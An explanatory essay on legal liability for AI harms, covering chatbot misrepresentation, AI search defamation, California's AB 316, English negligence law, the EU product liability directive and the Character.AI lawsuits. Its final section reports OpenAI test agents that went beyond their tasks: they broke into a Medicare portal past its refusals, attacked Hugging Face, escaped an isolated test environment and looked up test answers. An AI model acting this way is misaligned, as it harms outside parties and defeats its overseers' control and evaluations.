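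The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, as its customer, a duty of care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on it. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

Moffatt received C$650.88 for the difference in fares, and C$812.02 in all with interest and fees. (Even that seems to be C$10 too little, because the two tickets add up to C$1,640.36 and the calculation uses C$1,630.36.)

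The decision is weak evidence of how a larger case would go. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It did not explain what kind of chatbot it used or produce the contract terms it relied on. Rivers found carelessness without any evidence of how the airline had tested the chatbot. In a claim worth millions, the company would bring such evidence, and the claimant would need experts to answer it.

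### Google's answer about a publisher

Google had a better argument than Air Canada for distancing itself from its AI's output, because its AI summaries draw on other people's websites. In January 2026, somebody searched for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI overview began with "yes" and described dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. The system had connected the publisher with other companies. The first article it cited didn't mention the publisher.

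The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google in February, by email and then through its online form. On May 28, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

German courts generally hold a search engine liable for the pages it links to only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. Google wanted the same rule for its AI overviews. The court refused because the overview was Google's own statement, with its own wording and structure and claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could also compare an overview with its sources without contacting the websites' owners.

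The court also worried about a gap in protection. The publisher couldn't sue the websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious falsehood might have nobody to sue.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that someone who makes a false statement isn't normally excused just because readers could disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable, and it would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

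This was an interim order to stop, and the publisher did not ask for damages. Damages in German law usually require fault, but such an order does not (LG München I, 2026), so the court didn't have to decide whether Google had been careless. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. In June, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google planned to appeal. A Berlin court decided another case about AI search within days of the Munich ruling, and *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) describes the debate as still emerging.

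### California bars one defence

California barred Air Canada's argument by statute without waiting for a company to win with it. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer how to wire a heater, and her house burns down.

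| The shop's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot came up with the advice by itself, so the shop isn't responsible | No |
| The fire started in the kitchen and had nothing to do with the heater | Yes, this concerns causation |
| No reasonable shop could have expected advice of this kind | Yes, this concerns foreseeability |
| The customer ignored a warning, or the heater lacked a safety switch | Yes, this concerns the fault of others |

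The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used the banned defence successfully, and cited Moffatt's case as an attempt to use it. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to wait decades for the courts to settle the matter. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence were still allowed, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025).

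Those amendments leave companies an argument close to the one they lost. A provider can't say that its model acted on its own, but it can say that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, which is Matthias's point about learning systems. Unlike the lost argument, this one leads to questions about what the provider tested, what complaints it had received and what it knew about similar models. That is a modest improvement for victims, who still have to prove every part of their case.

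*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. In Raine v. OpenAI, a pending California case, the claimants say that ChatGPT contributed to a young man's suicide and that OpenAI had a duty to protect vulnerable users. According to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), OpenAI replies that ChatGPT told him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. AB 316 would not exclude that reply, because it concerns how much care the company took.

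### How English law would treat harm from AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has tried to show that English law can already handle most such cases. Its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody set out to cause. The statement isn't binding, but courts have cited the group's earlier statements on digital assets, and Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find this one persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

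The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies that build and use AI together. People without a contract will mainly have to rely on negligence, which covers only foreseeable kinds of loss.

**Vicarious liability** doesn't cover errors by the AI itself, because the rule requires a wrongdoer who is a legal person and an AI system isn't one. If an employee uses AI carelessly, the employer is liable as usual.

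This seems to favour companies that replace employees with software. A hospital is liable for a careless radiologist but not, on this basis, for a program that misreads the same scan. A **non-delegable duty**, which an organisation still owes after giving the work to someone else, fills part of the gap. Hospitals owe one to their patients, and employers owe their staff a safe system of work. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks a hospital could be liable for a fault in a vendor's diagnostic tool even if the hospital took every reasonable step. The hospital could then seek a contribution from the vendor.

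Air Canada would probably have lost in England too. The Taskforce thinks a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A clear notice that the answers are AI-generated and unreviewed makes this less likely. That advice could encourage companies to put a disclaimer on every chatbot and keep using it for customer service. Courts would then have to decide whether customers can reasonably rely on a chatbot that the company recommends while warning that nobody has reviewed its answers.

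The Taskforce's approach to defamation would also cover Google's summaries. A company is more likely to count as a publisher if it deliberately uses AI to make public statements in the course of its business. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, adds that several common defences won't be available for statements that AI wrote without human review. Whittaker was in the expert group that the drafters consulted.

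#### Several wrongdoers, and the victim's own fault

Claimants normally have to show that they would have escaped harm if the defendant had not been careless. They may be unable to show this when several organisations were careless. Suppose a patient will suffer permanent damage if her treatment starts more than an hour late, and three organisations each carelessly delay it by 40 minutes. Without one organisation's delay, the other two would still have delayed treatment by 80 minutes, so each can say that she would have suffered the damage anyway.

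Under English law, if the three organisations' combined carelessness caused the damage, it may be enough to prove that each one made a "material contribution" to it. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this rule shouldn't apply to AI. None of the three could then avoid liability by blaming the other two. But the patient would still have to prove that each was careless and that its share of the delay mattered. The rule wouldn't help her if only one organisation had been careless and the rest of the delay was nobody's fault.

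A user's own fault can reduce damages but not eliminate them. The Taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it has serious hazards and that a safer road exists. Damages may also fall if a user ignores the instructions or doesn't step in when errors first appear, particularly in a business. Moffatt did neither and, unlike the driver, had no reason to suspect a problem.

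#### How far responsibility reaches up the chain

Developers of a tool for one task are more exposed to liability than developers of general-purpose models. A general-purpose model has so many uses that a claimant may find it hard to show that its developer should have foreseen the one that hurt her. If a criminal misuses the model, the developer is unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The Taskforce compares such a developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman finds that comparison weak, because misuse of a powerful model could do far more widespread damage.

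The Taskforce is tougher on developers when the AI acts autonomously. It thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Mandagere explains that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child. A careless adult usually can't escape liability just because a child's deliberate act came between the carelessness and the harm. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to children who have left their parents' care, but drew the opposite conclusion about blame. The Taskforce's comparison seems to fit existing AI better, since companies keep updating and controlling the systems they sell.

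### A patient whom a triage tool ranks too low

Suppose an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital in England, uses an AI triage tool to rate how urgently emergency patients need a doctor. A vendor built the tool on another company's general-purpose model. Ruth, who is 58, arrives with nausea and jaw pain, which can be signs of a heart attack. The tool rates her as non-urgent, and a nurse accepts the rating. Ruth waits four hours and suffers lasting heart damage. A month earlier, the vendor had switched to a new version of the model without repeating its tests on patients with unusual symptoms.

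| Who | What Ruth would have to show | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | No responsible body of nurses would have accepted the rating | Depends on how alarming her symptoms looked and what the nurse knew about the tool |
| The trust | The nurse was careless, the trust chose or introduced the tool carelessly, or it breached its non-delegable duty | Probably liable |
| The vendor | It should have known that the tool made dangerous errors that staff would struggle to spot, and it failed to take reasonable care | Probably liable, because it skipped the tests |
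| The model's developer | It should have foreseen this use, and carelessly let the model be unsafe for it | Probably not liable, unless it promoted the model for triage |

Ruth would normally sue the trust. If the nurse was careless, the trust is vicariously liable. If the nurse wasn't, the trust may be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it never trained its staff to recognise the tool's limits. The trust also has a non-delegable duty, so it can't require Ruth to sue the vendor instead.

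The trust could then try to recover its payment from the vendor, either under their contract or under a 1978 Act that lets a court divide the cost between people liable for the same damage. The vendor may be in a worse position than either the trust or the model's developer. A&O Shearman describes companies in the middle of the chain as squeezed, because a vendor may have to accept liability to its customers while the developer refuses to accept any to the vendor. A small vendor might be unable to pay a large claim, which would leave the trust to bear the cost.

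Even if everyone admits carelessness, Ruth must prove that proper care would probably have prevented the damage. If medical experts put the chance at 60%, she can recover for all of it, but at 40% she would normally get nothing. She may also have to show what a properly tested tool would have done. An expert could enter her details into a tested version 100 times, and if it rated her as urgent in 90 runs, that would be good evidence. But the expert would need the tool, the old version of the model and a record of what the nurse typed.

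If the trust should have kept that record and didn't, a court can judge Ruth's evidence generously and the trust's critically. Mandagere calls this principle "claimant benevolence". It gives organisations a reason to keep good logs, though it doesn't guarantee that Ruth will win.

#### The clinician's position

The nurse's conduct is hard to judge. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what she did, and whether that opinion stands up to logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to record why they used an AI tool and why they agreed with its output. A nurse with a crowded waiting room will barely have time to do that for every patient.

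A clinician may also be at fault for ignoring the tool. The Taskforce thinks a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI, and gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is good at finding tumours. So a clinician could face a claim for trusting a bad tool or for rejecting a good one, and might not know which she had. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warns that doctors shouldn't automatically absorb liability for tools that others developed, supplied or introduced. A doctor who did would be an example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

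#### If everybody was careful

Now suppose the vendor had tested the new version thoroughly, the trust had trained its staff, and the nurse had good reason to trust the rating, but the tool failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that relying on the tool was reasonable, so there was no breach of duty and the claim fails. Ruth would then have to claim against the vendor or the model's developer, but they weren't careless either.

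The non-delegable duty might save Ruth's claim. A&O Shearman and Mishcon de Reya both understand the Taskforce to mean that the trust can be liable without any carelessness of its own. But English courts have traditionally used this duty to make an organisation answer for the carelessness of the people it gives work to. The duty is much less certain to cover a tool that failed when nobody was careless, and her lawyers might have to take the point to a higher court.

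Strict product liability would avoid that question, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Ruth probably can't rely on the Act because the triage tool is only software, though she probably could if the same model had been built into a heart monitor. This distinction is hard to justify, and the Law Commission is reviewing the rule.

### Whether existing law is enough

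The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence can't apply to AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). But Herbosch writes in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that legal scholars often doubt whether the law can hold AI's developers and deployers liable, and attributes this doubt to an assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive.

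Their worry about opacity has a fairly good answer. Negligence concerns what people did, so Ruth doesn't have to explain how the model works internally. She can challenge the vendor's choice of data or its failure to repeat the tests. The Taskforce recommends this focus on conduct for software that has developed through machine learning, and cites a Singapore ruling on automated trading. The greater obstacle is that the vendor holds the test records, so Ruth needs a court order to obtain them and people who can understand them.

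The critics seem to be right about the cost of proof. Ruth may need experts in cardiology, emergency nursing and machine learning. Lawyers might risk that expense for a badly injured patient, but nobody would pay three experts to recover C$650. Moffatt won without experts because the tribunal inferred carelessness from a plainly wrong answer. The European Union's new product liability rules ease the burden of proof with rebuttable presumptions. The Taskforce offers claimants less because it set out to describe English law, not to reform it.

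*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) treats foreseeability as central to this area of law. Courts usually ask only whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, as in Hilbert's comparison with a many-sided die. The vendor could easily foresee that its tool would sometimes miss a heart attack, even if it couldn't foresee that the tool would miss Ruth's. Lior points out that AI companies often claim they can't know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision, but this test doesn't require them to. If courts accepted that claim as an excuse, it would undo much of what AB 316 and the Taskforce try to achieve.

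Foreseeing the kind of harm doesn't prove carelessness, however. The Taskforce accepts that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it very hard to predict how the system failed. A vendor might know that its tool will miss one heart attack in a thousand, do everything reasonable to reduce that number, and still not be liable in negligence to a patient whose heart attack the tool misses. The patient's claim would fail because nobody was at fault, not because fault was hard to prove. Fault law leaves such losses with the victim, as it did long before AI.

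Whether existing law is enough depends on what it is supposed to do. It looks capable of making careless companies pay, at least when the damage is large enough to justify a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, also defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the development of general-purpose models. But existing law doesn't guarantee compensation for everyone whom AI harms. The Taskforce's confidence also calls for some caution because, as Whittaker explains, part of its job is to promote the use of English law. Few claims about AI have reached the courts, so most of the Taskforce's conclusions are predictions.

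The Taskforce is less confident about AI agents, which may behave unpredictably when they work together. For instance, an agent might break into a computer system that nobody told it to enter. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce concedes that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the law further. English courts can do that only when somebody brings a suitable case, and the first claimants would risk losing and paying the other side's costs.

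## Europe's new product liability rules for software

Ruth, the English patient whose triage tool might fail even if everyone was careful, would have a better claim in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and requires its manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defect, even if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. It replaces a 1985 directive. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and many look likely to be late.

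### What counts as a product, and who made it

The directive covers software whether people install it on a device or use it over the internet. It treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, along with any company that puts its own name on a system somebody else built, or that substantially modifies a system and then supplies it. A hospital that only buys and uses a triage tool is not a manufacturer, so claims against the hospital still depend on other national law.

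An injured person can often choose between several defendants. If a medical app relies on another company's defective model, both companies can be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. These rules are useful when the contributors are in different countries, as in Tran's chatbot example.

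Each liable company owes the victim the whole amount, even if another person contributed to the harm. Tesla owed only 33% of the compensatory damages for the Key Largo crash. Under the European rule, a manufacturer whose defective system helped cause such a crash would have to pay bystanders in full, and could then try to recover a share from the driver.

Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop and supply it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds it into a commercial product, the company is liable for its defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. Charging for the software makes the activity commercial. So does collecting users' personal data, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other services.

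Information isn't a product under the new directive either. The Court of Justice of the EU applied the same limit under the old rules in 2021, when it rejected a claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper who had followed its mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that a chatbot's advice is information too. That argument seems weak, because a chatbot produces its answer by running, and the directive covers software because it can cause damage "through its execution". Courts haven't settled the point, which could decide many claims about general-purpose chatbots.

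### How a court judges a system that learns

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can continue to learn after the sale. One of the directive's recitals, which guide courts but don't bind them, says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The legislators thus treat unpredictability as a feature that the manufacturer chose, whereas Matthias argued that manufacturers can't be liable for what they can't predict.

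The manufacturer also has to allow for foreseeable misuse, including by people who, like McGee, fail to concentrate. Warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a court has found one item defective, it can treat others from the same production series as defective without examining each one. That could help many claimants when thousands of customers use the same version of a program.

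But strict liability doesn't make a manufacturer pay for every mistake. Suppose Ruth's triage tool misses one heart attack in a thousand and experienced nurses miss three. It is unclear whether patients are entitled to expect better. The directive sets no error rate, so a court would have to decide whether to compare the tool with a nurse, a rival tool or some ideal. If it chose the nurse, Ruth might lose even under the new rules.

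The manufacturer can also avoid liability under the development risk defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Providers of opaque models will probably use this defence often.

Member states may remove the defence. Finland's draft law omits it, while at least nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, have kept it, according to Inside Privacy. A person harmed by an undiscoverable fault could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

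### Responsibility for updates

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification under its control. It keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which for most AI systems means as long as people use them.

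The directive doesn't oblige companies to issue updates. But if a company leaves a security hole open and a hacker uses it to injure somebody, the company can be liable for the whole loss. The victim may receive less, or nothing, if she carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

A victim has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification, which can include changes an AI system makes to itself as it continues to learn, starts a new period.

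### What the claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove carelessness, but a defect in an opaque model can be just as hard to prove, so the directive helps her with the evidence.

The claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. At her request, the court then orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present technical material in a form she can understand. To protect trade secrets, the court can redact documents or limit who attends a hearing. The company can also ask for evidence from her.

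If she still can't prove everything, she may be able to use a rebuttable presumption.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | It withholds its test results |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | It keeps no log of its operation, though the law requires one |
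| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect | A robot lawnmower leaves the garden and hits a passer-by |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | A car's braking software is faulty and the car hits the one in front |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | She would have to explain how a neural network reached its output |

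The last presumption matters most for AI. A claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, whereas many national courts would ordinarily demand a high degree of probability. She doesn't have to explain how the model works, or even how its workings make her case harder to prove. The company can dispute that proof is excessively difficult, and can rebut any of the presumptions with evidence.

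Countries already differ on how much difficulty is enough. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than the directive. This may be unlawful, because the directive generally forbids states from being stricter or more lenient. The presumption about safety rules will also help less at first, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including logging, have been postponed.

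Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, adopted broader disclosure rules than the government had proposed. German courts will be able to order evidence from suppliers, regulators and other third parties as well as from the defendant, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). An independent expert can examine sensitive material such as source code or training data, which the other side sees only through its lawyers. But third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their failure to disclose evidence doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective.

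A victim still has to sue before she can use this right. At a hearing in April, described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the consumer federation's Felix Methmann asked for a right to disclosure before a lawsuit. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, saw little need for it because he expected companies to volunteer evidence early to discourage hopeless claims. Companies may do this when the evidence favours them, but otherwise they have every reason to wait and see whether the victim can afford to sue.

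### One injury under the old and new rules

Suppose Elena, who has diabetes, pays for an app that calculates her insulin dose from a photograph of her meal. One evening it recommends three times the dose she needs. Her blood sugar falls and she passes out, breaking her wrist and her €300 phone. She also loses €6,000 in pay. The model runs on the company's servers, where she can't inspect it, and the company had updated it a week before the accident.

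| Question | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Unclear | Yes |
| Can she see the company's tests? | Depends on national procedure, which may give her little | Yes, if her claim is plausible and the request proportionate |
| Who must prove the defect? | Elena | Elena, unless a presumption applies |
| Who must prove that it caused her injury? | Elena | The court presumes it once she establishes the defect, because low blood sugar is typical of too much insulin |
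| Does it matter that the update introduced the fault? | Possibly, because the fault arose after the company first supplied the app | No |
| What can she recover? | Her pay, but not the phone | Both |

A document the Austrian Parliament published on the reform lists the same weaknesses in the old rules: unclear definitions for software, a heavy burden of proof in complex cases and no compensation for property damage below €500.

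Under the new rules, Elena could make her claim plausible with the photograph, a screenshot of the recommended dose, her hospital record and a doctor's opinion. The court could then order the company to produce its logs and the tests it ran on the update. If the company refused, the court would presume a defect. If it complied but nobody could explain why the model had misread the meal, she could argue that a triple dose was an obvious malfunction, or at least that a defect was likely.

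The company would probably look for mistakes Elena made, such as entering the wrong weight or ignoring an alarm from her glucose monitor. Her fault could reduce or eliminate her compensation, but the app's terms of service couldn't. National law would determine whether she gets anything for pain.

Her claim would be much harder to prove if the app had recommended a dose 10% too high on a day when she had also exercised heavily. She would still have to show that a defect was likely, but the dose might not look like a malfunction, and the exercise might explain the fall in her blood sugar. The presumptions help most when the output was plainly wrong and the victim kept a record of it.

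### The starting date, and which countries are ready

Elena can use the new rules only if the company put the app on the market on or after December 9, 2026. As first published, the directive applied to products put on the market after that date, and the old rules continued to apply to those put on the market before it. Neither covered a product that went on the market on December 9 itself. In May 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

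The date of the injury doesn't determine which rules apply, so someone hurt in 2030 by an app from 2025 might still depend on the old ones. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new rules. But where safety law sets no other threshold, a change is substantial only if it creates or increases a danger and the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee the change. A provider that predicted from the start that its model would keep changing could argue that no later change was substantial.

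At least four of the 27 member states have adopted their laws. In the summer, Reed Smith counted three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Germany, one of the twelve, published its law on October 27. Others may have followed in the autumn, but in early November Eversheds Sutherland expected many countries to struggle with the deadline (*Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). Ireland's government says it will be on time, though it had published no draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

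Delay could hurt victims, because a person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. In a country that is late, Elena would have to persuade a court to interpret the old national law, as far as its wording allowed, in line with the new directive, or try to claim compensation from the state.

Northern Ireland must adopt the directive too, but the rest of the United Kingdom doesn't have to. On October 8, 2026, the Law Commission proposed that British law should also treat software and AI as products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Commission's final report is due in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

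### What stays outside

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but many of the harms AI causes fall outside these categories.

| Harm | Covered if a defect caused it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car injures a motorcyclist | Yes | Personal injury |
| A chatbot causes depression that a doctor diagnoses | Yes | Medically recognised psychological harm |
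| Software destroys a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes | Private data, if the loss costs the family money |
| An AI agent deletes a company's database, as at PocketOS | No | Only people can claim, and data used for work don't count |
| An airline's chatbot misstates a fare, as in Moffatt's case | No | Purely financial loss |
| Software discriminates against job applicants | No | Discrimination alone doesn't count |
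| A facial recognition match leads to a wrongful arrest, as in Lipps' case | Probably not | Lost liberty isn't on the list |

Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives the similar example of bad career advice from a language model, which the new German law won't cover. The law also excludes damage to property used only for work. Victims in these cases keep any rights they have under other laws, such as contract or data protection law. But people harmed when an automated decision refuses them a loan, a job or a benefit will seldom gain from the new directive.

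### The withdrawn law on fault

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of them with claims based on fault. It would have covered any kind of damage that national law recognised, including discrimination, and claims against deployers as well as providers.

Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before the victim sued. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. The claimant would have had to prove the defendant's fault, show that this fault had probably influenced the AI's output, and prove that the output caused the damage. The court would then have presumed the link between the fault and the output. For systems that weren't high-risk,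 this presumption would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

An employer might ignore the provider's instructions for supervising its hiring software, and the software might then reject a qualified woman. She might be able to prove that the employer ignored the instructions, but not that proper supervision would have changed the result. The proposal would have required the court to presume that supervision would have changed it, unless the employer showed otherwise. Her claim would still have failed if nobody had been at fault.

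In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme because it did not foresee agreement on it, and it formally withdrew the proposal later that year. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) connects the withdrawal with a broader worry about over-regulation that followed the American turn towards deregulation. He describes a shift in European policy from compensating for harm to preventing it, mainly through the AI Act.

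Supporters of the withdrawal argued that companies already faced the AI Act and the new product liability rules, and that a third law would add cost and confusion. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, replied that dropping it would leave victims with differing national laws and mainly benefit large technology companies.

The argument about overlap is convincing for physical injuries, where Elena's claim no longer depends on fault. It is weaker for the hiring and lending systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, because the harm they do is mostly discrimination or financial loss. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, but a rejected applicant may have no way to discover those facts. The withdrawn proposal could have helped her get them. For now she also lacks the protection of the AI Act's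 duties to prevent such harm, which don't apply yet.

### A favourable ruling against a company that couldn't pay

American courts have faced some of the same questions in lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, along with Google and its parent company. She alleged that her son had fallen in love with a chatbot on the app that was named after a *Game of Thrones* character. She also alleged that Character Technologies neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

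In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to go ahead. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Her distinction between design and ideas resembles the European one between software and information. It shows how a claimant might keep a case within product liability law by challenging how a company built its chatbot rather than what the chatbot said.

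The ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove a defect. In early 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in several states, so no jury considered whether the app was defective. dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that five cases were settled and that Character Technologies had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Kentucky also sued in January, alleging that the chatbots led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

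On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports from the court papers that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the $20 million Disney offered to license its technology would cover less than three months of losses. The company blamed legal and regulatory pressure as well as its operations, but Mint attributes the monthly losses to the cost of computing and staff. Even without lawsuits, the company might not have had enough money to compensate people later.

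The company hopes to resolve all the legal claims against it through the bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits, and people with unsettled claims usually share whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the proceedings are paid. If the assets are worth $50 million and the liabilities $100 million, creditors can recover on average at most half of what they are owed. Even a family that could prove its whole case might receive far less than its loss.

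Character.AI planned a December 1 auction, subject to court approval, of assets that included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general object that the proposed contract would not make the buyer honour existing privacy promises or deletion requests, according to International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. Deleting all the chats could also hurt victims, since the chats may be the best evidence of what happened to them.

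Garcia had also sued Google, which could pay. Google had licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, and it joined the settlement. The European directive makes it easier to find a defendant that can pay, because each liable company owes the full amount, but this helps only if one of them has money. An authorised representative could be a small firm with few assets, and the Bundestag has asked the German government to consider requiring these representatives to carry insurance.

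The directive also allows but does not require member states to set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without public money. Methmann suggested a fund like the one that protects German travellers when a tour operator goes bankrupt. The Bundestag has asked the government to examine a privately financed fund, but the request isn't binding.

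## OpenAI's agents and the intrusions nobody ordered

Sewell Setzer's mother could sue over a product her son had used. The organisations whose computers OpenAI's AI agents broke into in June and July 2026 weren't using the agents, which OpenAI was testing. In June, an agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In July, a large group of agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody told the agents to attack either target. They exceeded the tasks OpenAI had set them, and in July they also left a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. If a person had done the same, prosecutors would have had a fairly ordinary hacking case.

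### How long it took anyone to notice

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Medicare case to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent got in anyway. The July attack happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack practice targets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it happened mainly because agents looked online for the test's answers instead of solving it.

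The Medicare dates below are in Australian time. Most come from emails tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The intrusion | June 19 | July 9 to 13 |
| The victim notices | After OpenAI writes to it | By July 16 |
| OpenAI notices | By August 12 | July 19 |
| OpenAI tells the victim | September 10 | By July 21 |
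| The public learns of OpenAI's role | September 24 | July 21 |

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because it searched billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, Australia might never have learned of the intrusion.

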